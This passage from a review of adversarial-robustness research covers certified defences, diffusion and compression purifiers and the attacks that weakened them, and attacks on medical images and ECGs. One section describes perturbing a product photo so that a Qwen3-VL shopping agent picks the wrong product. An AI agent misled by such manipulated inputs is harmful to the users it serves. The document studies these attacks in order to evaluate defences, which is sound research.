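| Cohen and colleagues | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
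| Carlini and colleagues, with a fine-tuned classifier | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

The 2022 system still leads at the two smaller radii, probably because it used a much stronger classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues used an older network, ResNet-110, to compare fairly with earlier work. With that network, the 2022 method certified only 57.0% at a radius of 0.5.

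Another approach avoids noise by limiting how fast the network's output can change. If moving the image by a distance d can change a two-class network's score by at most K × d, then the prediction for an image with score s cannot change within a distance of |s|/K. K is called a Lipschitz constant. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), such networks need only one forward pass to certify an image. Their guarantee also lacks the 0.1% chance of error found in the noise-based guarantees.

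These networks have lower certified accuracy than smoothing. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest such networks so far, with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet they certified 22.4% of images at a radius of 1, far below the best results from smoothing. On CIFAR-10 they certified 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, while Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

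### From L2 to L∞

Most of the attacks in earlier sections have an L∞ budget, while Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 radius. To cover every attack within an L∞ budget of ε, the radius must be at least ε√n, the L2 length of a perturbation that changes all n values by ε. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, that is about 1.74. A certified radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only up to an L∞ budget of about 2.3/255. The mismatch is worse for larger images. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the usual budget of 4/255 requires a radius of about 6.1, and even a radius of 3 covers only about 2/255. A cleverer calculation from the same votes won't help, because Cohen and colleagues proved that p can't guarantee anything beyond the L2 radius.

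Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover the standard CIFAR-10 budget. The best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about 65 percentage points higher. This gap exaggerates the weakness of certified defences, because the two figures come from different networks and the L2 guarantee also covers many perturbations outside the L∞ budget, such as large changes to a few pixels. Some methods certify an L∞ budget directly. CROWN-IBP, for example, calculates how far any permitted perturbation could move the network's scores. However, Sun and colleagues note that methods with exact guarantees scale poorly to large networks.

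Comparing both measures on the same classifier is fairer. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) did this for a smoothed classifier of network traffic. The classifier's accuracy under attack was up to about 30 percentage points above its certified accuracy. Some of that gap exists because only the certified figure included inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The attacks also used PGD examples transferred from another model, so a stronger attack would probably have narrowed the gap.

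## Purification with diffusion and compression models (2021–2026)

Certifying one image can take 100,000 noisy copies. Adversarial purification also uses random noise and a diffusion model, but usually on a single copy of the image. This takes far less computation but provides no proof of robustness, so researchers can only test the defence by attacking it. In early tests, diffusion purifiers were more robust than adversarially trained classifiers. Better attacks have since removed much, but not all, of that apparent robustness.

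### How DiffPure works

Nie and colleagues published the best-known purifier, DiffPure, in 2022. It places a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier, and neither network has to learn from adversarial examples. As Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) describe it in *NADD*, the defence works like this:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the incoming image, up to a level chosen in advance.
2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from that level, removing a little noise at a time until none is left.
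3. Give the resulting picture to the unchanged classifier.

Suppose the noise level corresponds to αₜ = 0.9, which gives the noise a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The noise is five times as large, which is enough to hide the perturbation at any single pixel but not the pattern across the whole image. In a linear model like Goodfellow and colleagues', with 3,072 equal weights, the perturbation would still move the output about ten times as far as the noise typically does. The reverse process therefore has to remove most of the perturbation. It rebuilds the image from what the model has learned about ordinary images, and may leave out a pattern that they don't contain.

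The choice of noise level involves a trade-off between reducing the attack's effect and preserving the class of clean images. In a simplified example, every image is a point on a line, with one class at 1 and the other at −1, and the purifier moves each noisy point to whichever is nearer. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, a clean image at 1 ends up in the right class 97.7% of the time, and an attacked image at 0.5 does so 84.1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, the figures fall to 69.1% and 59.9%, so the attack makes less difference, but the purifier gets nearly a third of clean images wrong.

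Nie and colleagues proved a general version of the first effect, showing that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise grows. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this theorem doesn't guarantee that a purified image stays in its original class.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 70.64% at the usual budget of 8/255. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 63.38% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 67.79% and a robust accuracy of 40.93%.

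Nie and colleagues measured these figures with APGD, the adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack, and estimated its gradients with the adjoint method. This method treats purification as a continuous process governed by a differential equation. The attacker gets the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the purified image, which saves a lot of memory because the states in between need not be stored. However, solving both equations in finite steps introduces errors that can send the attack in a poor direction.

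### What a full attack has to compute

Ordinary backpropagation keeps the output of every layer in memory until the backward pass. Each denoising step runs a whole neural network, so 100 steps need roughly 100 times the memory of one. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) report in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that, on a purifier that takes 1,500 steps, ordinary backpropagation exceeded their GPU's memory beyond 150 steps.

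Their framework, MEFA, relies on gradient checkpointing, an older technique that saves memory by repeating some of the computation:

1. Run the purifier forwards. After each step, save the image and the random noise used, and discard the network's internal values.
2. Go back to the last step, rerun it with the same image and noise, and compute the gradient through that step alone.
3. Combine this with the gradient from the later steps, discard the internal values again, and move to the step before.

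If D is a denoising step that turns xₜ into xₜ₋₁ using the noise zₜ, each backward move computes

∂J/∂xₜ = (∂J/∂xₜ₋₁) · (∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ)

This applies the chain rule exactly. The saved images take up little space compared with the network's internal values, so GPU memory use stays about constant however many steps there are. The attack takes about twice as long because it runs each step forward twice.

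Computing time is then the main obstacle. If an attack takes 200 steps and averages its gradient over 20 random draws at each step, and the purifier uses 20 denoising steps, one image needs 200 × 20 × 20 = 80,000 forward evaluations of the diffusion model, plus the backward passes. Checkpointing raises the forward evaluations to about 160,000. Even without checkpointing, a sample of 512 images, a common size in this field, needs about 41 million. According to Du and colleagues, a 100-step attack on some purifiers can take several days.

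Randomness also affects the final score. If the system classifies an attacked image correctly on 60% of draws, the image has a 60% chance of counting as robust when scored on a single draw, and about a 93% chance when scored by majority vote over 51 draws. For an image classified correctly on 40% of draws, the same vote lowers the chance from 40% to about 7%. More draws therefore make the results for borderline images more consistent, but they can raise or lower the total score. DiffBreak, a 2024–2025 re-evaluation of diffusion purifiers, scored them by majority vote. Du and colleagues average the classifier's outputs, usually over 50 purified copies.

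### How the scores fell

Lee and Kim (2023) introduced the surrogate process, which approximates the gradient using fewer computing resources. The attacker runs the reverse diffusion with fewer, longer steps and backpropagates through these steps. Combined with PGD and EOT, the method cut DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%. Yoon and colleagues' 2021 purifier scored 66.91% under BPDA but only 33.48% under the new attack. On ImageNet, the same approach left DiffPure at 38.71%, barely below the original figure, though Nguyen and colleagues describe the protocol as using only 20 attack steps for ImageNet, compared with 200 for CIFAR-10.

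Lee and Kim also proposed a defence that adds noise gradually over eight diffusion runs. Its accuracy under their attack was 55.82% on CIFAR-10 and 42.15% on ImageNet. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, and never designed one for the new defence. In a small test, Räber and colleagues cut its accuracy to around 20%, but they used a budget of 8/255, twice the usual one for ImageNet.

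DiffAttack (2023) computed gradients through the purifier in segments and changed the loss to reward perturbations that made the diffusion model reconstruct the image badly. It reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they ran DiffAttack and tested each resulting image with 50 purified copies.

They attribute such gaps to stopping at the first random failure and counting it as a successful attack. Even if a purified image is classified correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who tests it after each of 100 useless steps will almost certainly see at least one failure. So DiffAttack's published score probably combined two opposing errors, a weak attack that made DiffPure look more robust and a lenient definition of success that made it look less robust.

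Du and colleagues measured much lower robust accuracy for every purifier they examined when they used exact gradients, 20 draws per step and 50 copies in the final test. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Purifier | Images | Earlier score | Attack behind the earlier score | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.64 | APGD, adjoint method | 42.75 |
| DDPM (diffusion in discrete steps) | CIFAR-10 | 54.69 | DiffAttack | 35.29 |
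| Energy-based model | CIFAR-10 | 54.90 | BPDA | 6.08 |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 40.93 | APGD, adjoint method | 22 |
| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 44.39 | APGD, adjoint method | 34 |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 510 images and have a margin of error of about four points or less. The ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so their margin of error is eight or nine points.

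The energy-based model had the largest drop. It gives natural-looking images a low "energy" and purifies an input with 1,500 small random moves that tend to lower its energy. *Stochastic Security* used this defence, and Hill, a co-author of that paper, helped to break it here. To get usable gradients, Du and colleagues trained a version of the model with smooth activation functions. This version still had 49.80% accuracy under BPDA, so the change of model explains little of the fall to 6.08%.

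BPDA did even worse against DiffPure. It approximated the purifier with the identity function and left accuracy at 86.08%, whereas PGD with exact gradients left it at 41.76% on the same images with the same budget and number of draws. The identity is probably a poor substitute for a diffusion model, whose output is insensitive to many small changes in the input and very sensitive to a few.

DiffPure's remaining robustness seems to depend on the attacker not knowing its random numbers. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Yiming Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 16.8%, or 4.98% with a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising. This attacker is unrealistic, because a defender can easily draw new noise for every image. But the result suggests that DiffPure works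 more by making the perturbation's effect hard to predict than by removing the perturbation.

### Why AutoAttack can overrate a purifier

Papers on purifiers often report scores under both AutoAttack and PGD with EOT, and the AutoAttack scores are usually higher. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure scored 63.06% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. The difference is nearly as large for the purifier introduced in *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Its best version scored 75.83% under AutoAttack, which would put it above every network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, but 62.13% under PGD with EOT.

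Dou and colleagues attribute the problem to obfuscated gradients. Randomness is probably much of the cause, because APGD decides when to shorten its steps by checking whether the loss has risen. With a random purifier, the loss also varies randomly, so APGD may shorten its steps too early or restart from an image whose loss was high only by chance.

AutoAttack's weakness against random defences seems to come more from how people apply it than from the attacks it contains. Du and colleagues' version of APGD, with exact gradients and 20 draws per step, left DiffPure at 42.75% accuracy, almost the same as PGD did. In Dou and colleagues' L2 tests, where AutoAttack also averaged over draws, it came within about four points of PGD against both DiffPure and their own best purifier.

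### Compression models that invent detail

Räber and colleagues investigated whether a compressor protects a classifier better if its output looks like a real photograph. Neural compressors usually learn to minimise distortion, the difference between the decompressed image and the original. Some also learn realism, meaning that their outputs, taken together, resemble natural images. A realistic compressor may replace the exact texture of the leaves on a tree with a plausible one.

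One of the models they tested, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, so they could vary realism without switching networks. They placed CRDR in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked both together with PGD, using the true gradients. Because CRDR is deterministic, they did not need to average over random draws. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

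| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 |

Most of their other experiments used only ten steps, which in this case nearly doubles the apparent robustness. With more steps the scores level off, and the realistic setting still scores higher than the low-realism one. This is partly because the classifier is more accurate on realistic images even without an attack. But after 400 steps, the classifier also keeps 31% of its clean accuracy in the realistic setting, compared with 17% in the low-realism setting.

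Räber and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. With an older compressor, Hyperprior, as the defence, accuracy was still 78.92% after 400 steps of PGD. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers gave 79.22%, so the real gradients were no more useful to the attack than random numbers. They then trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients for BPDA, which cut accuracy to 0.98%.

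Against the realistic version of CRDR at 4/255, ten steps of the same BPDA attack left 47.62% accuracy, compared with 35.88% for true gradients. With a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, true gradients reduced accuracy to 1.30%. Räber and colleagues conclude that the model's robustness is not due to gradient masking. The evidence is fairly good, but success with a large budget shows only that the gradients are useful. It does not show that PGD finds nearly every adversarial example within a small budget.

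CRDR is also fast, processing 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's purifier took over an hour. But when Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, it lowered the accuracy of every one. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found in 2021 that older denoisers made robust classifiers easier to attack.

### NADD, PurSAMERE and AMRM-Pure

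Nguyen and colleagues' NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure but guides the reverse process back towards the input. It picks a random target at an L2 distance of 0.75 to 1 from the incoming image, and mixes this target into each denoising step:

next image = (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step) + w · target

The target has to be close enough to keep the image in its class, but not so close that it restores the perturbation. NADD stops using the target once the noise falls below a set level. Without this cut-off, robust accuracy was close to zero because the process restored the perturbation.

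In the CIFAR-10 configuration, the formula for w gives the target more than 85% of the weight at every guided step. Most of the heavy noise therefore disappears because NADD mixes the incoming image back in, not because the diffusion model removes it. This makes it doubtful that the extra noise is the main source of robustness, although the score improved in tests as the noise increased.

NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients. Robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images was 59.52% under an attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, and clean accuracy was 90.22%. They did not report whether a longer attack lowered robust accuracy, and they left attacks tailored to the guided steps for future work.

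NADD's main result is 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, two points above the 42.15% for Lee and Kim's defence. But Räber and colleagues list that 42.15% as a result under PGD, and they do the same with the DiffPure figure that Nguyen and colleagues give, so the comparison may mix two attacks. The gain in speed is clearer, since NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image and Lee and Kim's defence takes about 47.

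Hoang and colleagues' PurSAMERE removes the randomness. It looks near the incoming image for a picture that a generative model can reconstruct well after adding noise. For a candidate x, it measures

R(x) = average of ‖x − x̂‖₂² / σ²

where x̂ is the model's reconstruction of x from a copy with noise of standard deviation σ. The search takes 232 steps, one for each noise level from high to low, and may move at most an L2 distance of 3 from the input. Every step uses the gradient at a slightly worse point nearby, which steers the search away from narrow dips that may only reflect errors in the model. The noise samples are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output.

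PurSAMERE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.08% after 20 attack steps and 67.9% after 200 (measured on a subset of 1,000 images), so longer attacks made little difference. But Hoang and colleagues used BPDA with the identity, the approximation that had barely worked against DiffPure. They compare their 67.9% with 42.2% for DiffPure, which they also label as a BPDA result, whereas Dou and colleagues report the same figure as a result with exact gradients. If Dou and colleagues are right, PurSAMERE faced a much weaker attack than DiffPure did. An exact attack on PurSAMERE would take a lot of computation, because each purification step already contains a gradient and the attacker would have to differentiate through all 232 steps.

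AMRM-Pure uses a model trained to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. The model's attention matrix records how much the model relies on each patch when filling in another. Dou and colleagues found that even a tiny adversarial perturbation changes this matrix a lot and makes the reconstruction worse. Their defence runs PGD in reverse, repeatedly changing the incoming image to lower the reconstruction error and clipping the total change.

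The best version of Dou and colleagues' defence uses a diffusion model fine-tuned on attacks against the purifier and classifier together. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.11%, and its robust accuracy was 62.13% under 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 draws. Without the fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 50.57%, so this form of adversarial training added more than 11 points. Dou and colleagues varied many settings but did not report results for longer attacks.

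There are two reasons to be cautious about the 62.13%. First, the fine-tuned purifier scored 51.34% with 20 time steps, 62.13% with 25 and 58.22% with 30. Such a large jump from five extra steps could mean that the attack is unusually weak at the chosen setting of 25. Second, the published purification step uses only the sign of a gradient. As with rounding, an exact gradient then contains no information about how the purifier's correction will respond to the attack. BPDA with a smooth function in place of the sign might be a stronger attack.

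### Purifiers for agents' screenshots

AI agents that shop or browse often work from screenshots, which contain photographs from many sources. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether diffusion purifiers could protect such an agent. Their agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, saw a shop page with five products and had to choose the one a user had requested. The attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel to make the agent choose it. Changes of this size are visible, but people could still recognise the products.

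Existing purifiers usually shrink the input to the diffusion model's resolution, often 256 × 256 pixels, which ruins small text. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking reduced one purifier's clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Processing the image as overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced clean accuracy by only 4.0 points.

The purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the regions that the agent's model attends to and less elsewhere. Lin and colleagues tested DC-4, a fast version with four denoising steps, against two attacks. In the first, an attacker unaware of the purifier used perturbations designed to survive ordinary web processing. The second, an adaptive attack, took 60 steps, passed gradients through the denoiser and averaged over two noise draws per step. The table gives the agent's accuracy in per cent on 60 attacked pages.

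| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| The same noise level everywhere | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the attended regions | 89.2 | 80.8 |

With so few pages, the 95% interval for DC-4's 57.5% is 45.0% to 70.0%. Lin and colleagues treat the adaptive scores as upper bounds, and their protocol continues the attack to 180 steps to check whether it has converged. Two draws per step is also very few for a random defence, so the 80.8% in particular needs to be tested with more draws.

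Aiming the extra noise at the attended regions made little measurable difference in DC-4. Without this targeting, accuracy against the unaware attacker was 84.2% rather than 87.5%, a gap too small to be conclusive with 60 pages.

### How much of the robustness is real?

The newest results come from quite different tests. The table lists accuracy, in per cent, under the strongest attack that each group ran at the stated budget.

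| Defence | Images and budget | Gradients | Draws per step | Steps | Accuracy | Effect of longer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic compression (CRDR) | ImageNet, 4/255 | Exact | Not needed | 400 | 19.2 | Down from 36.1 at 10 steps |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Exact | 20 | 200 | 59.5 | Not reported |
| AMRM-Pure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Exact | 20 | 200 | 62.1 | Not reported |
| PurSAMERE | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | BPDA | Not needed | 200 | 67.9 | Little change from 20 steps |
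| DC-4 | Shop pages, 64/255 on one photo | Through the denoiser | 2 | 60 | 57.5 | Protocol includes a check at 180 steps |

Räber and colleagues make the best case that generative purifiers add real robustness. They argue that realistic images resemble the classifier's training data, and that the detail the purifier invents masks some of the adversarial perturbation. Their results support this: accuracy rose with realism at every attack length and had nearly stopped falling by 400 steps. Du and colleagues set out to expose weak evaluations, but under their exact attack DiffPure still classified more than 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, even though its classifier had never been trained on adversarial examples.

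The opposing view is that the gains mostly reflect testing against weak attacks. Approximate gradients, short attacks and poor handling of randomness have all inflated scores, which fell substantially when these problems were corrected. The results with known noise also suggest that much of the remaining protection comes from unpredictability, and an attacker can reduce this protection by averaging over more random draws.

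Purifiers differ in how much of their reported gain remains when attacks use exact gradients. An undefended classifier scores about zero under these attacks, so DiffPure's original result on CIFAR-10 implied a gain of about 71 percentage points. With exact gradients, about 43 points remained, or three fifths of the gain. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, just over half remained. For the energy-based model, only about a ninth remained, so the sceptics are clearly right about that model.

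DiffPure lost its lead over adversarial training. Its 42.75% is about 20 points below the 63.38% of the adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and close to the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' much older network scored under AutoAttack. NADD and AMRM-Pure would nearly close that gap if their scores of around 60% hold up. Both scores come from the defences' own designers, so the most useful next test would be a longer attack by another group, with more draws and, for AMRM-Pure, a smooth replacement for the sign.

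## Attacks and denoisers on medical images and signals (2018–2026)

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued that medicine is an unusually attractive target because a diagnosis can determine who gets paid. They also showed that standard attacks work on diagnostic networks. Defenders have since tried denoisers on medical images. Denoising carries an extra risk there because the fine detail it removes may be the sign of disease.

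### Diagnostic networks and the billing argument

Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, each for a two-class task. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and the third melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The PGD attack took 20 steps with a budget of 0.02, which is about 5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

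They also tested adversarial patches, which visibly cover part of the image. A variant of EOT made each patch work on any image, in any position and at any angle. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The transferred attacks came from a separately trained network with the same architecture.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
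| PGD, transferred | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch, transferred | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

Guessing between two classes gives 50%, so even the least successful transferred attack left the network worse than a coin toss.

Finlayson and colleagues argued that the US healthcare system creates financial incentives to attack medical classifiers. The system spent about $3.3 trillion in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some providers already choose the diagnostic codes that pay most, and insurers respond by demanding test results as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation too. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb photographs of harmless moles until the network recommended surgery. There is evidence of such a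 motive, since a Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Insurers have the opposite incentive, and could perturb mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for operations.

Software could catch a fraudster who submits another patient's image, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. A small perturbation leaves those personal features intact. If the attacker perturbs only borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree, a human reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong.

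These scenarios are hypothetical, and most require the attacker to alter the image file between the camera and the network. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that imaging devices could store a hash of every image, a short code that changes if any pixel changes. This protects against altered files better than a denoiser does, because it works however the attacker computed the change. It wouldn't protect against an adversarial patch stuck on the lens.

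### Are medical images easier to attack?

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) compared four white-box attacks on the same three tasks, again with ResNet-50. The fourth, CW, is a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that runs PGD on the difference between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a budget of 1/255.

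| Attack | Steps | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.03 | 93.99 | 87.62 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1.15 | 1.90 | 29.98 |
| BIM | 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| CW | 20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

They concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which they said often need a budget above 8/255. But that figure came from earlier work on targeted attacks, which have to make the classifier output one particular class out of a thousand. When Niu and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on ImageNet in 2020, a budget of 1/255 cut an undefended ResNet-152 to 0.5% accuracy, about the same as the skin classifier here. At this budget, there is little sign that medical images are easier to attack.

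PGD may be more effective than FGSM at smaller budgets. With a budget of 0.3/255, PGD reduced the chest X-ray network's accuracy to 0.56%, while FGSM reduced it to 16.26%. Versions of the task with three and four classes were even easier to attack. However, saving an 8-bit image rounds each pixel to a whole level, which erases a change of 0.3 levels. An attacker with this budget would need to feed unrounded pixel values directly into the network or use a file format with finer levels.

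Ma and colleagues gave two reasons for the vulnerability. The first is that medical images contain rich biological textures, which make the network sensitive to large areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The second, which they considered more important, is that networks designed for ImageNet are too large for simple medical tasks, so the loss rises very steeply around each image. Their plots show much steeper slopes around the medical images, but they did not compare large and small networks on the same task, so the plots can't show that size is the cause.

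Later results fit the second explanation poorly. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, found that the invisible watermarks hospitals use to protect patient data can cause misdiagnoses. MobileNetV2, the smallest of the three networks they tested, was the most vulnerable. The largest losses, almost 50%, came on CT scans with only two classes, although Ma and colleagues had found that extra classes made a task easier to attack. This evidence is indirect because the watermarks don't follow the network's gradient.

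A study by Shah and colleagues, which Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) describe in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the first explanation some support. BIM images made on one retinal network reduced the accuracy of a second network by 45%, but reduced that of a hybrid system that relies on detecting lesions by only 0.6%. If the perturbation acts mostly on irrelevant texture, a system that looks for lesions should be harder to fool. But the images were made on a conventional network, and an attack on the lesion detector itself might have done far more damage.

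### Are the attacks easy to detect?

Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors could recognise attacked medical images almost perfectly. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. One detector applied a random forest classifier to the values in the network's second-to-last layer, and its AUC was above 98% for every attack on every task. On natural images, comparable detectors often scored below 80% against some attacks. Detectors trained on images attacked with FGSM also recognised the three iterative attacks, with an AUC of 100%.

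The proposed reason is that the network's representation of a medical image is simple, with activity concentrated in a small region. An attack noticeably shifts the network's attention from the lesion to unrelated parts of the image. On a natural image, the attention only moves between parts of the same object, such as a cat's ear and its face.

All these attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector, as in the tests where Grosse and colleagues' detector had looked so good. Ma and colleagues themselves expected that an attack on the diseased regions might produce features that look normal. A later method, the hierarchical feature constraint, can be added to any attack to hide its unusual features. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) report in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* that it worked on both X-rays and retinal images.

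Even without such tricks, detection is less reliable than Ma and colleagues' results suggest. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained five detectors on BIM images of lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They tested the detectors on a mixture of clean images and images attacked with a budget of 0.004, about one grey level. The best detector caught every PGD image of the lungs and breasts without a false alarm, but was only 90.0% accurate on the brain scans. A random forest like Ma and colleagues' was 67.1% accurate on the mammograms.

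Smaller perturbations were harder to detect, but Joel and colleagues considered this less worrying because such perturbations also cause fewer errors. That may be true of their networks, but Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray network was almost always wrong at less than a third of this perturbation budget.

### Where taking more steps helps

Joel and colleagues compared detectors and also measured how much FGSM, BIM and PGD, at equal perturbation budgets, reduced the accuracy of VGG16 networks that distinguish malignant from harmless findings. PGD with a budget of 0.004 reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on the CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on the mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on the MRI scans.

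In all three cases, the accuracies before and after the attack add up to about 100%, which suggests that PGD reversed nearly every prediction, including those that were originally wrong. An attack that pushes away from the network's own prediction, instead of from the true label, would have this effect. It would also explain why the CT network appeared to keep a quarter of its accuracy, since reversing its wrong predictions would make them correct.

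BIM was as strong as PGD. On a mixture of clean and BIM images, the networks were 50.58%, 50.18% and 50.00% accurate. If half the mixture was clean, accuracy on the BIM images alone was about 25.8%, 24.0% and 7.6%. These figures are almost identical to the PGD results, so PGD's random start made no practical difference.

FGSM was weaker than PGD overall, but the gap shrinks when a single step already reverses most predictions. In Ma and colleagues' results, PGD's lead was about 30 percentage points for skin images with a budget of 1/255, and 16 points for chest X-rays with 0.3/255. For retinal images and chest X-rays at 1/255, it was less than two points because FGSM had left PGD almost no room to improve. Ashraf and colleagues quote an earlier mammogram study by Joel's group in which the largest drops were 52.5 points for FGSM and 52.86 for PGD. An attack on a two-class task can't do better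 than getting every image wrong, so FGSM often catches up as the budget grows.

### Electrocardiograms and smoothed perturbations

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage many times a second. The voltage usually changes gradually, so neighbouring samples are strongly correlated, like neighbouring pixels in a photograph. PGD does not constrain neighbouring samples to change together. If the gradient is positive at one sample and negative at the next, the attack raises the first and lowers the second, and with a budget of ε it can add a jump of up to 2ε between them. The resulting trace has square steps that do not occur in real heartbeats.

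Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) solved this in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, published in final form in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. They attacked a 13-layer network that classifies short single-lead recordings, like those from a smartwatch, as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms or noise. The network was 88% accurate on clean recordings.

Smoothing the perturbation after the attack would ruin it. Suppose PGD adds +10, −10 and +10 to three neighbouring samples, and the smoothing replaces the middle value with a weighted average using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle change becomes 2.5 − 5 + 2.5 = 0, and the attack is gone. Han and colleagues therefore put the smoothing inside the attack:

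x_adv = x + (1/5) · (θ ∗ K₁ + θ ∗ K₂ + … + θ ∗ K₅)

Here θ is a raw perturbation with one value per sample. Each θ ∗ K is a smoothed copy, in which every value is a weighted average of its neighbours, and the five sets of weights K span between 5 and 19 samples. The attack works like this:

1. Run ordinary PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 10, and use the result as the first θ.
2. Smooth θ, add it to the recording and compute the network's loss.
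3. Backpropagate through the network and the smoothing to get the gradient with respect to θ.
4. Move each value of θ by 1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip it to between −10 and 10.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until θ has had 40 updates.

The smoothing weights are positive and add up to 1, so the smoothed perturbation also stays within the budget. Changes that alternate in sign cancel before they reach the network and have no effect on the loss. The attack has to find slowly varying changes that remain after averaging, much as an attack through a denoiser has to find a perturbation that remains after denoising.

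The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues counted only changes to "normal", the most dangerous error because untreated patients have a higher risk of stroke.

Han and colleagues then showed the traces to two doctors, one a specialist in heart rhythms. On average, the doctors judged that the original and attacked traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 of 250 pairs. In a second test, the doctors had to pick out the adversarial trace from each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% of the time for the smoothed attack. Guessing would give 50%, so Han and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the smoothed traces indistinguishable from real ones, but these traces were much harder to spot than those from ordinary PGD.

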